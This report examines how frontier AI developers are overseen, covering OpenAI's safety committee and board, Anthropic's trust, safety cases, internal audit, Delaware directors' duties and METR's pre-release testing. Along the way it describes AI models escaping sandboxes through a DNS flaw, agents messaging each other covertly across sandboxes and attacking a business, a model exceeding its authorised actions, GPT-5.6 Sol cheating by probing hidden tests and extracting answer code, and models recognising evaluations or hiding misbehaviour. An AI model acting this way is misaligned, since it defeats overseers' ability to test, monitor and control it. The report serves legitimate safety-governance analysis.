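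OpenAI has since adopted some rules that stop work without waiting for a committee. If its monitoring system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The company also built a "Control Room" that can cut off a research workload's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report on a Chinese technology site. The 30-minute rule is useful because work stops if doubt remains, whereas the SAG's procedure lets Leadership go ahead while more evidence is sought. However, the rule only works for dangers that set off an alarm, and a model that gives good advice on growing a pathogen might not trigger one.

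### A single officer instead of a committee

Anthropic gives a comparable job to one named person, the Responsible Scaling Officer. OpenAI says its two reports parallel those in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, so the main difference is who acts on them. Under the October 2024 version of that policy, the reports went to the chief executive and the officer, who together decided whether a model had reached a threshold and whether to deploy it. Anthropic has since adopted version 3.0, which the Future of Life Institute criticised for going back on commitments to pause.

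An officer who shares the decision is harder to ignore than an adviser. If the officer refuses to sign, the chief executive has to persuade them or overrule them openly, and after an accident everyone knows whose judgement it was. But one person cannot be an expert on pathogens, hacking and AI research, and may be a close colleague of the chief executive. An officer with a small staff to run tests and read across the domains would almost be a catastrophic-risk team. Without such a staff, the officer, much like the SAG, judges reports that other people wrote.

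### Safety cases

Safety cases come from older safety-critical industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes them as defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that AI developers use them to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. If a test report shows that a model solved 12 of 40 hacking problems, for example, the developer has to explain in the safety case why 12 is low enough, and critics can then challenge that explanation.

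*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes three main kinds of argument that a frontier model is safe. An inability argument claims that the model cannot do the dangerous thing. A critic would look for weak tests, or for signs that the model underperformed on purpose. Fewer of these claims remain true as models improve, and nobody can make one about Astra and hacking. A control argument accepts that the model has the ability but claims that safeguards would prevent the harm. A critic would try to beat the safeguards, as OpenAI does when it has teams of its strongest models try to escape their security boundaries and reach the live internet. An alignment argument claims that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. This is the hardest kind to check, because a model may behave well in tests and badly elsewhere, and OpenAI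 concedes that it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm.

Training runs need safety cases too. OpenAI's handling of its largest run in August suggests what the safety documentation it proposed in September would have to cover. Help Net Security quotes the company as saying that it would keep the run on hold while it trained at a smaller scale to see how the model behaved, checked that its safeguards worked and gathered more evidence of alignment. By November OpenAI had introduced safety cases and was requiring stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. A safety case for continuing a run therefore has to address what the model would try to do as well as whether the sandbox would contain it.

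The escape from a training run in September shows why it helps to set out the steps. A simple control argument for a training run might have three steps: the model cannot reach the internet; if it does, monitors will notice; and if they notice, someone will stop the run before it does damage. The first step failed. IT之家 reports that the model exploited a fault in the configuration of DNS, the system that translates web addresses, and got limited internet access. The monitors did notice, so the second step held. With the argument written down, a reviewer can see that the isolation needs repair and can ask whether the other steps had also relied on it.

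The builders usually have to write the safety case because they know the system best. They also want it to succeed, so somebody else has to look for flaws in it. A catastrophic-risk team is an obvious choice where one exists. At OpenAI the job now falls mainly to the SAG, whose members are company leaders with other work to do. They may ask independent experts for an opinion on the evidence, but the framework doesn't require this. A safety case can do harm if nobody is given the time and access to look for its flaws, because every later reviewer reads the same document, and a well-written argument may be more reassuring than the untidy results behind it. In the arithmetic for shared faults, the safety case would then raise *c*, the chance that one error misleads everybody.

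A developer can reduce that danger with little effort by naming one person to argue against each case and keeping that person's objections in the case file. Writing down what would make the case invalid also helps. OpenAI already does something like this under its Frontier Governance Framework, recording why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might fail. A new technique for getting round a model's refusals would be one such condition, and the case should go back for review if one appears.

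### What internal auditors can check

In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2024) uses "internal audit" to mean the third line of the three lines model, though people also use the term loosely for any inspection a company carries out on itself. The third line is a group that examines whether the company's risk management, controls and governance work, and reports to the board, usually through an audit committee. Its head, often called the chief audit executive, proposes what to examine based on where the risks are greatest, and the board approves the plan.

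The Hugging Face break-in suggests what auditors might find. Constantin reported, citing OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that the company had no monitoring running on the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. An auditor who visited in the spring would probably not have foreseen the escape, but could have asked who decided which test runs to monitor, on what evidence, and whether anyone had compared earlier predictions about models with what the models later did. If staff were exempting runs from monitoring based on unchecked forecasts, the board needed to know.

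Estimating how likely a model is to escape requires testing it. This is risk assessment, and internal auditors can't take it over without losing the independence they need to audit it. Suppose a board with no catastrophic-risk team asks its auditors to assess biological risk, and they choose the threats, design the tests and sign the conclusion. When the audit plan later calls for a review of how the company assesses biological risk, the auditors would have to review their own work. Auditors can repeat a sample of tests to check whether the reported results are accurate, but they shouldn't decide which dangers matter or how much risk the company should accept.

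If a developer abolishes the job of reviewing all the risk domains together, internal auditors can tell the board that nobody is doing it, but they cannot do the job themselves.

Schuett lists three limitations of internal audit. Audits add friction, because engineers have to find documents and answer questions while trying to finish a model. Senior management can capture the auditors, who work in the same building and may hope for a career elsewhere in the company. And an audit's value depends on whether the individual auditors can spot a bad practice. The third limitation is probably the most serious in AI. An experienced bank auditor knows what a sound lending process looks like, but few people can tell whether a test for sandbagging is any good, and most of them already work for AI developers or for the outside groups that test models.

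The evidence from other industries is encouraging but may not carry over to AI developers. Schuett cites studies that associate internal audit with stronger financial controls and better fraud prevention, but well-run companies may also be more likely to have good auditors. Fraud and accounting errors are also familiar problems with settled standards, while there is no agreement on what would count as an adequate test for loss of control. Schuett presents internal audit as an obvious first step that might not be enough.

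### Setting up an audit function

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) work through the practical choices in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, starting with what to audit. They distinguish audits of the model, the systems around it and the company's governance, and compare them on how quickly the findings go out of date and how much trouble the audits cause.

| Audit | Typical question | Findings go out of date | Cost | Friction with releases |
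|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Do the dangerous-capability tests reflect what the model can really do? | Quickly | High | High |
| Systems | Would logging and monitoring catch a breach in live use? | More slowly | Medium | Medium |
| Governance | Who can stop a release, and do warnings reach them? | Slowest | Low | Low |

A developer that has just dispersed its risk specialists should start with a governance audit. The auditors could check who now performs each of the six functions of a catastrophic-risk team, then follow one worrying result to see how far up the company it got. This needs little AI expertise. It would also have caught the missing Critical standard in OpenAI's framework, which anyone could find by comparing the text with what the company was about to do. But a company whose tests are worthless can pass a governance audit, so at least some model audits have to follow.

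A developer can employ its own auditors or hire a firm. In-house staff are less of a security risk, since fewer outsiders see sensitive material, but their independence is more open to doubt. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixture, with a chief audit executive inside the company who brings in outside specialists and controls what each of them sees. This would help with the shortage of skilled people, because a developer could hire a virologist for three weeks a year. But it gives the chief audit executive a lot of power, and if management captures that person, it also controls what the specialists see.

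The usual annual audit looks too slow for AI. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major model releases come about every 110 days, so an annual auditor would miss about three between visits. Auditing everything continuously would be expensive and would wear out the staff who answer the auditors' questions. Gomez and colleagues recommend auditing different subjects at different frequencies. Based on how quickly findings go out of date, a sensible plan might be to audit governance once a year, systems two or three times a year, and the main tests before each major release.

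All of this depends on access. Organisation charts and written policies show how a process should work, but auditors need interviews, incident records and raw logs to find out what people actually did. This second kind of evidence is more sensitive, and Gomez and colleagues suggest protecting it with measures such as secure rooms and access that expires.

### How common these roles are

Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of twelve AI developers against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They give a score, their reasons and the supporting passages for each company on each criterion. Overall scores ran from 34 per cent for Anthropic to 8 per cent for Cohere, with a median of 18 per cent.

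The median score for risk governance, which covers decision-making, challenge and audit, was 20 per cent. The median for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and only Anthropic documented a similar position. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal audit. A company that adopted the best practice any rival had committed to on each governance point would score 75 per cent, but the same exercise gives only 28 per cent for analysing and evaluating risk. Companies could therefore improve their governance now by copying existing commitments, but better risk analysis may require methods that nobody has developed.

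These scores measure what companies have promised in one kind of document. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that actual practice may differ and that scoring involves judgement. A listed company with a large audit department would score zero if its framework did not mention the department. The benchmark is also based on an earlier proposal by Siméon Campos, who co-wrote the study, and his colleagues, so a developer with a good but unusual arrangement could score badly. Neither problem would explain the median score of zero for having a risk officer, since a company could mention that post in one sentence.

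For its Summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, under 37 indicators, and sent some companies a survey. Seven experts then graded each company in six subject areas, and the index publishes their average grades. Two of the areas are relevant to internal checks. "Safety frameworks" includes risk governance, and "governance and accountability" covers company structure and the treatment of whistleblowers.

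| Company | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | B |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C- |
| Meta | C- | D+ |
| xAI | D | F |
| Z.ai | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

The reviewers advised Google DeepMind to appoint an executive risk officer and set up independent audit because they could not tell which internal body could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement. Anthropic leads in both the index and the earlier study by Stelling and colleagues, and no company does very well in either. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks because the index's four indicators under "safety frameworks" have the same headings as the four parts of the study. OpenAI's grades predate the changes of July and August, so they apply to the company when it still had its Preparedness team.

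### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, according to the Reuters report *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). In November OpenAI named Astra as an example of a model held back because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

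OpenAI's decision not to launch GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence so far that internal checks can stop a release, and it came after the reported end of the Preparedness team. Staff reportedly found the fault in tests, and the finding reached people who could act on it when the launch was only weeks away. OpenAI's other stoppages that year mostly came after something had gone wrong. The company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, and halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after the September escape.

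It is less clear why the check worked, because OpenAI has not explained who raised the problem or whether the SAG recommended the delay. The decision also came two months after the company's agents had attacked another business and within days of another escape. Executives had rarely had a stronger reason to be careful. The same finding a year earlier might have led to a warning in the documentation and a launch on schedule.

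OpenAI also had a commercial reason to fix this fault, because customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions. A model that worked perfectly for nearly everyone but gave real help to one bioterrorist in ten million users would test internal checks much better, because a delay would hurt the company and mostly benefit people outside it.

Outsiders also hear about very few of the decisions. A shelved release can become news, but if executives launch a model against a reviewer's advice, the public may never find out. The headlines of September 2026 could have appeared whether internal checks caught nine dangerous models in ten or only one. California's lawsuit alleges a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", as ITPro quotes the attorney general. The SAG's records could help settle the matter, because they should show how often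 the committee advised against a release and how often Leadership went ahead anyway. OpenAI could publish those two numbers without revealing anything about its models.

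## Oversight by the board of directors

OpenAI's executives can overrule the SAG, and the board of directors can overrule the executives. Unlike a safety team, a board can also dismiss the chief executive, and it can hire lawyers or engineers to investigate the company without asking management first. But directors work part-time, and most of what they know comes from managers.

### How a test result reaches a director

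Under OpenAI's arrangement of July 2026, a tester who finds that a new model gives worrying help with a pathogen reports it to the biology lead. The finding then goes to Saachi Jain as head of safety, then to the SAG, then to the company's leadership, and finally to the directors. The warning can get lost without anyone lying, because each person shortens it and decides how alarming to make it. If each of the four steps before the directors passes on nine in ten serious warnings (an invented figure), about 66 per cent reach the board (0.9⁴). A tester who can write directly to a director avoids this chain.

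Directors who get a paper the evening before a launch have time to read it but not to commission another test. With Astra, OpenAI announced its first finding within a day, so a board that waited for its next scheduled meeting would have been far too late.

Directors also learn more when executives are absent. The New York Stock Exchange requires a listed company's audit committee to meet separately with management, the internal auditors and the outside auditors. An internal audit function would therefore give directors one source of information besides the executives, but no similar rule entitles an AI company's safety testers to meet privately with directors.

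### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board set up its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) on 28 May 2024, two weeks after the head of the company's Superalignment team resigned. Four directors led it: Bret Taylor as chair, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and the chief executive, Sam Altman (OpenAI, 2024). It had 90 days to make recommendations to the full board. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run the National Security Agency, joined in June. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, joined later that summer. Altman was still a member then, according to OpenAI's announcement of Kolter's appointment, so he was helping to oversee his own decisions.

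Altman left OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in September 2024, and Kolter became its chair. Peters reported in *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board that can stop its model* that the SSC would become an independent committee of the board with authority to delay launches. OpenAI said at the time that company leadership would brief the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases, so Altman and his colleagues still supplied the evidence, although he no longer had a vote.

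Since October 2025 the SSC has belonged to the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI's business, which is a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose). The Foundation and the company have separate boards but largely the same directors, which weakens the separation. In November 2025, Kolter was the only one of the committee's four members who sat on the Foundation's board but not the company's, and he had the right to observe the company's board meetings (Fortune, 2025).

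Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the SSC on 9 September 2026 and will attend the company's board as a non-voting observer, according to the OpenAI Foundation. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later evaluated frontier models for the US government. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that neither OpenAI nor the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. This view should make him harder to reassure with a well-written safety case, and he can judge for himself whether a test for sandbagging is sound. However, he is one part-time member of a committee whose chair also runs a university department.

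### What OpenAI promised California and Delaware

OpenAI began as a charity, so the attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed its restructuring in 2025. They agreed not to oppose it in return for commitments set out in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

The broadest commitment requires OpenAI's directors, on safety and security matters, to consider only the company's mission of making AGI benefit humanity, not what shareholders stand to gain. This rule is unusual for a company preparing to sell shares to the public. It is also hard to enforce, because a director who wants a launch for the revenue can nearly always describe it as good for humanity.

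A contract between the Foundation and the company must give the SSC an effective right of approval over company actions relating to safety and security. The committee can also require safeguards or halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. It can therefore stop a model that stays below High in every domain but whose combined capabilities look dangerous. OpenAI must tell California before making material changes to the committee's authority.

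Kolter gets less information than this power calls for. Under the memorandum, he can attend the company's board and committee meetings, and he receives whatever the company's board regularly gets, plus any other safety information management shares with that board. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted the commitment as "all director information regarding safety and security". But if executives don't tell the company's directors about an escaped model, the memorandum doesn't entitle Kolter to be told either. It doesn't mention private meetings with testers or access to raw results, though a contract that OpenAI has not published may provide for them.

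A clause about resources could make up for this. It requires the company to give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff, models and research access it reasonably needs for its mission, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable. On a plain reading, the board could demand five evaluators who work only for the SSC. There is no public sign that it has. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of campaigners who opposed the restructuring, found that the Foundation had hired people for grants and general operations but, as far as the public can tell, nobody to help it oversee the company. The group also cites testimony by Taylor, who chairs both boards, that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the Foundation is a "grantmaking organization". That view makes the board less likely to ask for evaluators.

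The attorneys general also wanted the Foundation and the company to share fewer directors. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) records a promise that within a year at least two Foundation directors, including the SSC's chair, would not sit on the company's board. Ten months later, OpenAI had added David Vélez and Robin Vince, who run companies that are large OpenAI customers, to both boards. Christiano's appointment the following month appears to meet the requirement a few weeks before the deadline.

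According to Fortune, Kolter said the agreements largely confirmed powers his committee already had. Their main effect may be that OpenAI can no longer weaken the committee without a law enforcement official finding out.

### Has the SSC ever stopped a model?

The committee has at least delayed some models. Kolter testified in May 2026 in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, over the company's change of structure. Lopatto and Field reported in The Verge that he said the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". The campaigners' report quotes him more fully as saying that on many other occasions the committee asked for information or more data before its final review, which ended up delaying the model. Kolter said management had not resisted.

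Kolter's sworn testimony is the best public evidence that a board committee can act as a real check at an AI company. The informal delays suggest that the members read the papers closely enough to notice gaps. Without the names of the models, outsiders cannot tell whether the committee caught a serious danger or asked for another week of routine testing. Management's lack of resistance could mean that executives respect the committee or that its requests were easy to meet.

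In his testimony, Kolter listed the Preparedness team among the groups that worked on safety at OpenAI, about 200 people in all. Both formal delays therefore happened while a catastrophic-risk team was still preparing evidence that the committee could question. There is no comparable record for the months since July 2026.

Two later decisions might have provided one. According to *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the SSC has the final say on new releases, including Astra, which OpenAI began to deploy in September. If so, the committee allowed the release of the first model OpenAI had rated Critical, but OpenAI has not published any reasons from the committee. Later that month, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). It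 is not public whether the SSC had any part in that decision.

The SSC's role before the Hugging Face break-in is just as unclear. Not For Private Gain lists the warnings OpenAI's staff had. Agents in supposedly separate sandboxes had been writing to each other on an improvised message board since 12 May. On 27 June responders traced suspicious activity to the cyber evaluation but advised that the company did not need to stop it. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and three days later the company resumed testing. The break-in followed within a week. The campaigners could not establish whether any of this reached the SSC beforehand. Either the committee failed to act on strong evidence, or it never received that evidence and its power to halt a release was irrelevant because nobody was asking it to approve one. OpenAI has since said that the SSC will oversee its investigation.

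### ChatGPT, Twitter and the 2023 board

Helen Toner, who served on OpenAI's board until November 2023, said on The TED AI Show podcast in May 2024 that nobody told the board in advance about the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," she said. She added that CEO Sam Altman had several times given directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so they could hardly tell how well those processes were working.

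OpenAI did not really dispute the Twitter story. Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after Toner left, replied in The Economist that ChatGPT had been a research project built on GPT-3.5, a model already available for more than eight months. Taylor also pointed to a review that the new board had commissioned from the law firm WilmerHale, which found that concerns about product safety had not caused Altman's removal.

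Shivon Zilis, another former director, told the court that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust among* (2026). Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, so she was not a neutral witness, but her account matches one Toner gave two years earlier.

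The company's reply and Toner's complaint can both be right. If the executives sincerely thought ChatGPT was a minor release, they had no reason to put it on the board's agenda, but it became one of the fastest-growing consumer products ever. Executives who decide what is important enough to report will sometimes make honest mistakes, and the board will not know there was a decision to question.

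Internal reviews can fail in the same way. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman was not telling the truth when he told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. A director reading a list of completed reviews could not have spotted the missing one without asking the lawyers.

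In November 2023 the board used its greatest power and dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board. He blamed "misunderstandings and a breakdown of trust" and denied trying to deceive the board, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported from the trial. The jury found for Altman's side, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), but the verdict is little evidence of what directors knew in 2022 because the case was about OpenAI's change of structure.

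Altman later said that the board could legally fire him but that "in practice it didn't quite work" (quoted in California Insider), and he called this a governance failure. A board's legal right to replace an executive is of little use if the board can't survive the reaction. The SSC's narrower power to delay a model may be easier to use, because a delay is a much smaller step and employees are less likely to revolt over it.

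### Anthropic's trust and the other boards

Anthropic took another approach. In 2023 it announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who have no financial stake in the company but hold a special class of shares. These shares let them elect some of Anthropic's directors at first and, in stages, a majority. Christiano was one of the first five trustees and left in 2024. The trust's first two choices for the board were Jay Kreps, co-founder of the data company Confluent, and Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix. Both know how to run a technology company but don't specialize in testing AI models.

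The trust chooses people who might block a release but does not approve releases itself, so its influence is slow. Under Anthropic's October 2024 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer had to tell the board and the trust before going ahead with a model, and give them the capability report and any feedback on it. That is better than a summary after the fact, although the same two officers controlled the report. A large enough majority of Anthropic's shareholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic did not say how large in its 2023 announcement.

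In 2025 the Future of Life Institute published scores showing how differently five companies approached oversight. Like the scores by Stelling and colleagues, these mostly measure what companies have documented.

| Criterion | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board committee overseeing risk decisions | 25% | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Other oversight body outside the board | 75% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
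| System for reporting combined risk data to senior management and the board | 50% | 75% | 25% | 25% | 0% |
| Central risk function | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

OpenAI relied on a board committee and Anthropic on its trust. Every company scored zero for a central risk function, including OpenAI, although its Preparedness team existed at the time. The assessors evidently wanted something broader or better established than that team. OpenAI's committee scored 90 per cent, but it depended on a central risk function that the assessors could not find.

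Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose directors also oversee search, advertising, cloud computing and self-driving cars. Under Google DeepMind's framework, serious findings go to internal safety councils, which probably explains its 50 per cent, but managers run those councils. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, controls most of the shareholder votes, so he could replace directors who tried to dismiss him. xAI is now part of SpaceX, which Musk runs. All of these companies or their parents signed the White House Accord of September 2026, which calls for a board committee, so the zeros in the first row may soon change.

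### What Delaware law requires of directors

Most large American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are incorporated in Delaware, where courts have held since the *Caremark* case of 1996 that directors must make some effort to find out what is happening in the company. Directors breach this duty if they set up no system for reporting on central risks, or if they have one and consciously ignore its reports.

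*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made the first of these more than a formality. Blue Bell Creameries sold ice cream contaminated with listeria, and three people died. A shareholder obtained the board's records and sued the directors. The complaint alleged that the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to report problems. Managers had received several bad test results, but the minutes contained no evidence that directors heard of them. The directors replied that the company had safety manuals and government inspections. Delaware's Supreme Court held that these concerned the managers' work and did not show that the board itself was monitoring food safety. The court considered food safety "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, and it let the case go ahead.

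The Boeing shareholder case followed in 2021, after two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people. On the facts alleged, the Delaware Court of Chancery found that no board committee was responsible for monitoring aircraft safety. The audit committee dealt mainly with financial risks, and the board had no regular process for hearing about safety. The directors treated the first crash largely as a public relations problem, so the court thought the claim could also succeed on the second ground. Boeing's directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to Boeing.

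Neither court held a trial, so neither found the directors liable. Such cases typically end without a finding of liability because a plaintiff has to show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job. Carelessness isn't enough, and most companies' charters protect directors from paying damages for it. A board with a safety committee that meets every quarter and keeps minutes will usually win, even if the committee completely misses the danger. Shareholders also need evidence early in a case, and in 2025 Delaware limited the company records they can inspect, mostly to formal board documents.

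The law gives directors of an AI developer a strong reason to have a committee, but much less reason to make it a good one. OpenAI makes little besides AI models, so their safety looks as central to it as food safety was to Blue Bell. The SSC mostly meets the first part of the duty, which is to set up a system for monitoring risk. The second part, responding to warning signs, has become more demanding since July 2026, because directors who have been told of one escape would find it hard to explain ignoring signs of another. A court might still treat the release of a dangerous but lawful model as a business risk, and Delaware judges are reluctant to second-guess directors about such risks. New AI safety laws weaken that defence by giving boards a legal obligation to monitor.

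Ordinary shareholders also have no claim on the OpenAI Foundation, which is a charity. If its directors neglected the SSC's work, suing them would fall mainly to the attorneys general.

### Which of the six functions can a committee perform?

With no risk team beneath it, a board committee is strongest on the fifth function, recommending release or delay. The SSC can also make that decision itself, which Preparedness never could. It is well placed to challenge the builders too, because Kolter and Christiano know the field and don't need a promotion from the head of research. Its requests for missing data have already delayed models. But the committee has to know what to ask for, and several of its best questions would once have come from a team that had spent weeks with the model.

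The committee could combine results across domains if it received all of them in enough detail. A cyber specialist like Nakasone and an alignment researcher like Christiano could read three domain reports together and notice a dangerous combination. They could probably do this for a few major releases a year, but they could not do it for every internal model and training run, and the July break-in came from an internal test.

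The committee can't choose threats or run tests without help. Directors can ask why nobody has tested for sandbagging, but someone else has to build the test, which takes months of technical work. They can commission an outside laboratory if they know early enough what they want examined. The evaluators OpenAI began to embed in November 2026, under the protocols in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, could also help if they can reach the committee without going through management. Minutes record what directors heard and decided, but an investigator would also need the results that never reached them.

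The cheapest way to fill these gaps is probably to use the resources clause in the California memorandum. Three or four evaluators employed by the Foundation, with access to the company's test logs and regular meetings with Kolter, would give the SSC evidence that no executive had edited. They would be, in effect, a small catastrophic-risk team with a better reporting line than the team OpenAI reportedly disbanded had.

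## Tests and reviews by outside bodies before release

Some outside organisations test AI models by setting them tasks and recording what they do, which produces new evidence. Others review the developer's risk report and look for gaps in its argument that the model is safe enough. A reviewer who reads only the developer's results will miss whatever the developer's tests missed, but can notice when a conclusion doesn't follow from the results.

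The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test models under voluntary agreements with developers. Their staff can draw on classified knowledge of weapons and cyber-attacks that a private tester would struggle to match. METR, a non-profit, mostly studies how much a model can do on its own and whether people could lose control of it. In June 2026 it published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and described the terms it had worked under.

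### How METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol

The evaluation began with a standard non-disclosure agreement. Because OpenAI was sharing confidential information, its communications and legal staff had to approve the text that METR (2026) published.

OpenAI then gave METR access to two versions of the model through an API, which let METR send tasks to the model while it stayed on OpenAI's computers. One was the final checkpoint, the model as it stood at the end of training. The other was a "railfree" version, presumably without the usual safeguards. Testers need both because a model's refusal to write an attack shows that its safeguards held, but not what it could do for someone who got around them.

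METR could also read the raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI supplied a guide to setting up Codex, its coding agent, and updated its answers to an earlier METR questionnaire about risk. METR's summary does not give the number of days METR had for the work.

The main test was meant to estimate the model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs. METR fits a curve to show how the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

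GPT-5.6 Sol cheated too often for METR to produce a reliable estimate, because the result depended on how METR counted the runs that involved cheating. METR calls it cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model put exploits in its interim submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software.

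| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all (it discards those runs) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The way cheating is counted can greatly change the estimated time horizon. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at 20-hour tasks, of which it succeeds honestly in three, fails honestly in three and cheats in four. The success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, which puts the horizon below 20 hours, and 70 per cent if it counts as success, which puts the horizon above 20 hours. Discarding the cheating gives exactly 50 per cent, but from only six attempts. When METR discarded its cheating runs, it had no data left for several of the most informative long tasks, and the upper end of the resulting interval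 is more than five years of full-time work.

There are reasonable arguments for and against counting it as a failure when a model steals the answer to a test. The model hasn't done the task, but it might have been able to do it without cheating, and the ability to break into the test is itself worrying.

METR considered none of the three figures robust, but it still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's framework. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion is probably right, but it relied partly on the developer's own numbers and partly on the assumption that progress had not suddenly jumped. METR deserves credit for publishing all three estimates, since its standard method alone gave a fairly ordinary 11 hours.

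### Time, versions and models that recognise a test

A tester who finds that a model cheated could fix the tasks and run them again if there is plenty of time, but may have to publish the first results if the release date is close.

Developers have a reason to keep access short and narrow, because every outsider with a login gives attackers another way in. According to its *Updates*, METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems. METR believed the attackers had reached nothing sensitive.

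The timing of a test also affects which version of the model outside testers see. METR got the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, while GPT-4o's red teamers got snapshots from different stages of training. Early testing gives the developer time to fix problems, but further training can make the results out of date. A sensible compromise is to test early and repeat some of the tests on the final version. Even then, the developer can change the safeguards after release. Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards on one of its public models in 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

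More time would not stop models from recognising that they are being tested. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that some of Anthropic's models recognised evaluations and changed their behaviour. Anthropic thinks its models may do this more consistently than researchers believe. A model could deliberately underperform on a test, either because a person told it to or because a weak score would improve its chances of deployment. Anthropic is trying to make its tests more realistic but concedes that its ways of measuring test awareness are imperfect.

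Testers can look in a model's chain of thought for signs that it is underperforming on purpose. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it had an AI system read the model's reasoning, which helped METR judge that this was unlikely. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist" to make METR more confident that the results were not misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). The checklist is a good idea, but an outsider who has only the company's answers cannot verify them.

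Reading the chain of thought works only if models write down what they have noticed. Apollo Research, another group with early access to GPT-5.6 Sol, found that the model mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 had, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. The newer model may be worse at recognising tests, or it may recognise them just as well but mention them less.

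METR had the same difficulty with the misbehaviour it saw. It was somewhat reassured that the cheating was open and that OpenAI had detected and reported other incidents, because a company that catches these would probably catch something worse. But METR also warned that it might worry more if it saw much less misbehaviour in future models, since they could have learned to avoid detection. It wrote that telling an honest model from one that hides its misbehaviour requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which traditional testing before release does not provide.

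### When a test causes harm

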